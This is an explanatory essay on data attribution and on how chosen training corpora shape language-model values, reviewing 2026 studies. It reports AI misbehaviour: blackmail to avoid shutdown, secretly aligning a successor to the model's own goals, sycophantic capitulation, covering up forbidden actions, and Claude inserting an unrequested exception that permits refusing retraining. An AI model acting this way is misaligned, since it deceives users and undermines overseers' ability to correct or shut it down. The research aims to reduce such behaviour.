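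One test measured how often one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only when both methods used the same kind of evidence. When they used different kinds, accuracy exceeded 65 per cent only when one method used shared words and the other used embeddings. Rankings from gradients and embeddings were almost unrelated.

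Part of the explanation is what each method counts as similar. The word-based methods often matched documents that shared a prompt template. Other methods sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff. The subjects differ, but in both the model explains what it can't provide. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that shared words alone may be a weak basis for attribution in instruction tuning.

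They didn't retrain any models without the top-ranked documents, so their results can't show which method is right. They warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports a convenient claim about influence. For example, a company accused of training on propaganda could try several methods and publish the one that ranked the propaganda lowest.

Retraining can also expose scores that only look accurate. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a small model to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", so the cause was known. Standard methods found the responsible training steps at more than four times the rate of chance, but ranking steps by gradient size, which ignores the behaviour, did about as well. Results for individual answers changed from run to run, and even between two samples from the same model. By contrast,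 in an earlier, closely matched set-up, removing the rewarded answers and retraining cut the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing random answers had no effect.

### Why values are harder to trace than facts

Researchers can usually check whether an attribution method has traced a fact correctly, because they can identify the documents that state it. *TRAK* (2023) describes a test in which researchers fine-tune a model on short abstracts, note which facts it gets right only after this training, and check whether an attribution method finds the abstracts that state them. Simple word matching can rival influence functions on this kind of task, according to earlier work that Kowal and colleagues cite. A preference for written terms has no comparable set of correct source documents, since some examples might recommend written terms openly while many others might just contribute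 a cautious tone.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often OLMo 3 7B abandons a correct answer when a user objects, a tendency that comes from many weak contributions. The rate rose from 12 per cent after SFT to 32 per cent after DPO. Yet only 11 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model giving in wrongly.

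The main cause was which models had written the answers. In about half the pairs, the chosen answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The larger model gives in to users 22.5 times as often, and OLMo learned that difference from answers on other subjects. Removing the 60,000 pairs that an attribution method ranked highest didn't reduce the tendency. Training on only that half of the data gave a rate of 35 per cent, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers lowered it to 0.6 per cent.

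Blank and colleagues needed at least 75,000 pairs to reproduce the full effect. If those pairs contributed equally to the 20-point rise, each would account for less than a thousandth of a point, far too little to detect by removing one pair and retraining.

Tracing can work when the cause is more concentrated. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, studied OLMo 2 7B, which had begun to comply with some harmful requests during DPO. Removing the flagged examples and retraining significantly reduced this compliance. But the post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* found that, for most behaviours, no attribution method it tested did better than removing data at random. For example, fewer than 0.2 per cent of documents contained the words relevant to the stock phrase "Your feelings are valid", but removing 10 per cent of the data didn't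 make the phrase any less common.

Interactions between sources also make values hard to trace. Suppose a model gives whatever advice is most common in its data. Two forums each supply 45 examples in favour of written terms, and a set of blogs supplies 40 against. Removing either forum does not change the advice, because the other still outnumbers the blogs, so each would seem to have no influence. Removing both reverses the advice. If each forum supplied 30 examples instead, removing either would reverse it, and each would seem wholly responsible. Averaging a source's effect over every combination of the others would deal with this, but 20 sources have over a million combinations.

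In bootstrapped data, a generator also processes the source text before the model trains on it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified activation features that make models misaligned and searched a million web documents for text that activates them. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and sarcastic opinion pieces. They then turned these documents into training examples, either by lightly cleaning the human text and inventing an instruction for it, or by having GPT-4o-mini write a new question and answer from it.

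Training Gemma 3 27B on the cleaned human text produced at most 4.6 per cent misaligned answers, and in that case about a third of the answers were incoherent. The newly written examples produced 10.4 per cent, with fewer than a tenth incoherent. Examples that GPT-4o-mini wrote from random documents produced about 4 per cent. The choice of documents therefore mattered, but its effect was clear only after a generator had rewritten them. The team couldn't tell whether the question-and-answer format or the generator's phrasing caused this.

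This study comes close to the experiment missing from research on retrieval corpora, because it passes different documents through the same generator and measures the trained model. But both sets of documents came from one corpus, the team chose one set for its link to misalignment, and the study measured harmful answers rather than opinions on contested questions.

An influence score applies to the finished training example. Dataset lineage may connect that example to a source document, but it can't determine how much of the influence came from the source and how much from the model that generated the example. The generator may also have passed on hidden preferences, as in subliminal learning.

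### Removing a source and rebuilding the data

The strongest available test is to remove or replace one source and run the whole pipeline again. To test the effect of personal blogs on a model's advice about family loans, a developer would:

1. Remove the blogs from the retrieval corpus and repeat the search with the same queries, so that the next-best documents take their place.
2. Use the same filters, generator and prompts to build the same number of examples.
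3. Train the same base model on the new data several times, with different random seeds.
4. Repeat all of this after removing an equally large random set of documents from the original corpus.
5. Ask all the models, including ones trained on the original data, the same questions and compare their stances.

The blogs are removed before the search so that the pipeline can find other pages, as it would have if the corpus had never included blogs. Deleting the finished examples would instead shrink the dataset. If the other pages lead to the same advice, the model would have given it without the blogs too. Removing documents at random shows how much the stances change from losing documents alone.

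Repeated runs are necessary because a model's stances vary with the random seed. If the standard deviation across seeds is 4 points, then with 12 runs of each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A real shift of 5 points would probably be detectable, but a shift of 1 point would not.

The cost depends mostly on the stage of training. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter generator makes 50,000 examples, reading 1,500 tokens and writing 500 for each, and a developer trains a 7-billion-parameter model on them. By the usual rules of thumb for computation, generating the data would take about 40 hours on a single modern GPU, and one training run about 45 minutes. Three versions of the data with 12 training runs each would take roughly 150 GPU-hours, or $450 at an assumed $3 an hour. A university group could afford that, though each extra source adds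 to the cost.

Pre-training the same model once on 3.18 trillion tokens, the amount of retrieval-based text in *K2-Horizon*, would take about 93,000 GPU-hours, or $280,000. The full set of 36 runs would cost around $10 million, not including the cost of generating text. Vetter and colleagues likewise say that filtering or adding their documents during pre-training was beyond their budget.

Developers already run smaller-scale tests of how data sources affect performance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing sources one at a time on smaller models and shorter runs, with half of the data from an established mixture and half from the new source. Adding questions about values to such tests would take little extra work. But a source that makes up half the data in a test may have a much larger effect than it would at its normal share. Paulo and colleagues' results also suggest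 that a small model may respond to different examples than the final model.

Even the full test measures only what a source contributes through one pipeline. The generator and the base model may both have been pre-trained on the same blogs, so removing the blogs from the retrieval corpus doesn't remove everything the models learned from them. The effect can also depend on the generator. The table gives invented percentages of answers that favour unconditional help, for two corpora and two generators.

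| Retrieval corpus | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| With blogs | 30 | 50 |
| Without blogs | 25 | 20 |

The blogs add 5 points with generator A, because it rewrites most of them as cautious advice, and 30 points with generator B, which keeps more of the bloggers' opinions. A developer who tested only generator A might conclude that the blogs hardly matter, then switch to generator B and get a model that gives noticeably different advice, even though the corpus is the same.

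## Choosing or filtering the corpus to obtain particular values

A developer who knows which values a model should have can choose its training text accordingly. If only the text changes and the model's values shift as intended, the text caused the shift. Several teams ran experiments like this in 2026. Most used text that language models wrote to specification, so their results show how chosen text affects a model but not what text a retriever would find.

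### Text about well-behaved AI

Much of what people write online about AI describes machines that deceive or turn on their makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns from such text how an AI is supposed to behave. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary text, mostly from the web. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove discussion of AI, about 9 per cent of the data, and replaced it with other documents. The other two got the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, which showed an AI acting well in a high-stakes situation for one model and badly for the other.

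Each test question described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, the model has to design its successor, and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. Six language models wrote thousands of synthetic documents for each of 2,671 questions, in the form of news stories, research papers, lectures and science fiction. Another 1,503 questions had no matching documents. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any post-training.

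| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51 | 40 |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

The rise from 45 to 51 per cent is weak evidence that the extra text about bad behaviour did harm, because guessing would give 50 per cent and there was no rise on the questions without matching documents. The drop to 9 per cent is much more convincing. There was also a drop on the questions without matching documents, although Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets in the same format, so the second set was not very different from the first.

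Adding good examples worked better than removing discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues point out that the AI in the added documents often considers the bad action and rejects it, while the filtered model was trained on almost no examples of an AI facing such a choice. The filtered model is still useful because it is the only one of the four that shows the effect of what people wrote about AI. Leaving that text in raised the rate of misaligned choices by 14 to 18 points.

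All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model given extra text about good behaviour. Post-training narrowed the gap between them from 36 points to 25. The model given extra text about bad behaviour ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. If so, a developer can't predict a finished model's values from the amounts of good and bad text in its corpus alone.

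The documents didn't need to be included from the start of training. After post-training, models made misaligned choices 15.2 per cent of the time if 500 million tokens of the documents had been added at the end of base training, and 13.2 per cent if about ten times as many had been added throughout. A developer could therefore try out a chosen corpus on an existing base model. Average scores on seven capability benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 points. Because each full run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, the team didn't repeat runs with different random seeds, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

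### Compassion for animals

Few people would dispute the value promoted in the experiment above, that an AI should not deceive its developers. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose concern for animals, which people weigh very differently. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on either documents or question-answer pairs, all favourable to animals, with roughly 2,500 to 3,000 items in each set.

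The documents presented concern for animal welfare as something that competent institutions practise and that leads to better results, without ever telling the reader to care about animals. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote them from a template filled with institutions, subjects and styles of reasoning picked at random from lists, so the findings they reported were invented. Appeals to trusted institutions worked especially well.

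On a test of 26 questions about situations involving animals, the model trained on documents scored 76.8 per cent and the one trained on question-answer pairs scored 40.4 per cent. But the first model learned from 5.12 million tokens and the second from 0.19 million, partly because only the answers in the pairs counted towards training. Because the first had 27 times as much text, the result is weak evidence about which format is better.

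The advantage also shrank quickly. After 2,500 ordinary training examples unrelated to animals, the scores were 47.9 and 41.7. After 5,000, they were 52.2 and 51.7, a difference that could be due to chance. Brazilek and Tidmarsh still conclude that training on documents is the more robust method, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Both scores rose between the last two measurements, so the test probably measures general skill at answering questions as well as compassion.

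The effect faded here but survived in Tice and colleagues' models, perhaps because Tice and colleagues used about a thousand times as much text. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training matters, because they added their documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions. Training order may be a weaker explanation, since ordinary SFT also sharply reduced compassion scores in another of their experiments, which started from a base model.

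A better-controlled comparison used the same pipeline but changed the topic of the documents. A model trained on documents about animal welfare scored 55.7 per cent, and one trained on documents about urban density, a topic with similar politics, scored 44.8 per cent, so the topic made a difference of about 11 points. The animal welfare documents also made the model more compassionate towards people, whom they never mentioned, and this effect lasted through later instruction training.

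Changing the generator had nearly as large an effect as changing the subject. With identical templates, training on documents generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7, compared with 38.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3 for Grok-4-Fast. Each figure comes from a single training run. The judge was also Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own writing.

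### Teaching the reasons for an action

Anthropic has trained its own commercial models on chosen text. In one of its tests, a model working through a company's emails learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude models from 2025 sometimes responded by blackmailing the engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests.

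| Further training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI acts well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The second and third rows of data both show an AI declining to do wrong. To generate the third, the team used a system prompt that encouraged openness, respect for rules and deference to people's decisions, then removed the prompt before training. The explanations in the answers accounted for most of the difference.

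The advice in the last row resembles the tests less, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives its opinion. Claude wrote questions based on sections of its constitution, a document that sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave. It then drafted an answer and rewrote it with the relevant section in view. When the team left out the rewrite, misaligned actions rose to 19 per cent, nearly as many as with no extra training.

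Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories weren't about blackmail. When they converted documents into conversations with the same content, the model learned the facts less well, but the difference was much smaller on open-ended questions about values. This is a fairer comparison of formats than the one in the animal study.

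The improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, but the team ran that stage on tasks meant to make the model less harmful, which pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. The result therefore doesn't show whether the effect would survive long training on other tasks, such as programming, and the animal study gives some reason to doubt that it would.

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less hopeful, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude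 Opus 4.5.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on dilemmas similar to the tests improved the test scores but not the results of wider audits. Their better methods generalised further, but to a limited set of tests. Lindsey's statement is a general judgement, not an experimental result, so it doesn't show which methods fail or how often. It is still a good reason to test a model on subjects far from those in the chosen text. If a corpus about family loans makes a model more generous in its advice on lending, its advice on inheritance may not have changed.

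### Why deleting examples often fails

The obvious way to get rid of an unwanted value is to find the training examples that express it and delete them. In *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, Google DeepMind investigated why this so often disappoints, using three traits of Gemini 3 Flash after SFT:

- Negative emotion, which the model expresses when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong.
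- Date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is really 2026 when asked to summarise documents from that year.
- Blackmail, in a version of Anthropic's test.

The researchers took 10,000 questions from OLMo 3's SFT data and paired them with OLMo's original training answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, or with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. They trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set. Date confusion and blackmail persisted in the model trained on Gemini's answers and largely disappeared in the one trained on OLMo's, although the questions were the same. Negative emotion fell with OLMo's questions, whichever model had answered them.

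The team had started with seven possible explanations. The table sets out how each one fared for date confusion and blackmail.

| Possible explanation | Result |
|---|---|
| Mild examples get past the filter, and the model generalises from them | Still open |
| Filtered answers carry hidden traces of the teacher (subliminal learning) | Unlikely, since teacher and student had different initial weights |
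| SFT brings back a "Gemini" persona learned in pre-training | Unlikely in its simple form, since the three traits behaved differently |
| The remaining answers suggest an assistant that would also have the trait | Still open |
| The questions leave the behaviour unspecified, so the model falls back on pre-training | Unlikely, since changing only the answers removed the trait |
| Certain questions cause the trait, whatever the answers | Unlikely, for the same reason |
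| Pre-training fixes the trait, whatever the SFT data | Unlikely, for the same reason |

The case against subliminal learning isn't conclusive, because Liu and colleagues found that small leanings can pass between unrelated models. The questions may well be part of the cause of the negative emotion, but the team didn't pursue this.

The most useful result came from mixing the two sets of answers. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, Gemini's answer or OLMo's mentioned a date. The trained model had date confusion when the team used Gemini's answers for those questions and OLMo's for the rest, but not when the team swapped the two sets. Yet dropping the 734 questions and keeping Gemini's answers to the rest hardly changed the confusion. Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 questions that involved role play. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 questions, most likely requests that a model had refused,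 was also enough to increase blackmail.

When a developer deletes training examples, the model seems to infer what to do in those cases from the rest of its data, whereas replacing the examples gives it something different to learn. Suppose a developer dislikes how often a model recommends written terms for family loans, and deletes every training answer that does so. The remaining answers about gifts, wills and shared flats may come from the same cautious generator, and the model could infer the same advice from them. Having a different writer answer the loan questions would probably do more. This fits Tice and colleagues' results, in which removing the discussion of AI and filling the space with unrelated documents helped much less than adding good examples.

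### Options for a mixed corpus

Most developers want a model that handles disagreement sensibly, which is harder to specify than a model that avoids blackmail. One option is to balance the sources, which requires deciding what to count. Suppose a forum contributes 900 posts against family loans by 300 people, and 300 bloggers contribute one post each in favour. The corpus is three to one against if the developer counts posts, but even if they count authors. Whichever count they use, the balance in the finished examples is what matters, and it is best to get it right before preference optimisation.

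A developer can also keep several viewpoints, in at least three ways. If six answers oppose a loan and four favour it, the model may learn to oppose nearly all loans. If all ten answers list both sides, it may learn to list both sides of everything. Answers can instead include the circumstances and reasons behind each view, for example by recommending a gift when the lender can spare the money and written terms when the lender will need it back. Kutasov and colleagues' results somewhat support this third approach, though they come from dilemmas where the right answer was fairly clear.

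With lineage records, developers can sample from original sources instead of datasets derived from them. This avoids double counting and the leanings that earlier generators added, but original text often needs more cleaning.

Finally, developers can write down the norms they want and use the document to guide the rewriting, as Anthropic did with its constitution. When the company published a new version in January 2026, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand the reasons for a behaviour to use good judgement in new situations. In May, Anthropic described *Model Spec Midtraining*, a related method that teaches a model the content of such a document before alignment training so that the training generalises better.

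Generated text may not follow the written norms. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to prepare prompts for documents that would make it seem natural for an AI to accept correction, even in extreme cases. Claude added an exception nobody had asked for, allowing a model to decline to carry out a change it finds abhorrent. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, however many documents it was trained on, although the method worked for other beliefs. This is one user's anecdote, but the mistake was easy to miss, and reading the prompts before generating the documents would have caught it.

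### Whether any mixture is neutral

One objection to choosing a corpus for its values is that the developer imposes a view on everyone who uses the model. One answer is that no mixture is neutral, so the model will take on somebody's values whatever the developer does. An unfiltered crawl favours people who post often and publishers who allow crawlers. Matching public opinion requires choosing a public, since the majority view of family loans in Norway may be a minority view in Nigeria. Giving experts more weight requires deciding who is an expert on family relationships. Even declining to answer applies a norm about which questions deserve an answer. *Alignment Pretraining* supports this argument with measurements showing that the ordinary web's portrayal of AI affected models even though nobody chose it.

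Leaving a corpus unfiltered is also a choice, but that doesn't make all choices equal. Some corpora are more one-sided than others on a given question, and developers can measure this. The choice also affects who has influence, since an unedited crawl reflects millions of writers, however unevenly, while a few employees can decide what goes into a chosen corpus. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that people with bad intentions could use methods like theirs, and leave open which values a model should have.

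A more modest defence of deliberate choice is that developers can document it, so other people can dispute it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh call for open disclosure of such interventions and for a process in which many groups help decide which values to encode. They released their data and templates, so a livestock farmer who thinks the documents exaggerate the commercial benefits of animal welfare can point to the specific sentences they dispute. If an undocumented quality filter excluded the farmer's own web pages, the farmer would probably never find out.

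A published statement of values lets readers object to a developer's principles, but it doesn't give them a say in those principles. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document, and promises to be open about the differences. To see how the company applied its principles, readers would also need the source texts, the rewriting prompts and some finished examples. A developer could publish a principle such as "respect the customs of different families" and still train the model on a thousand answers that all recommend a written contract.
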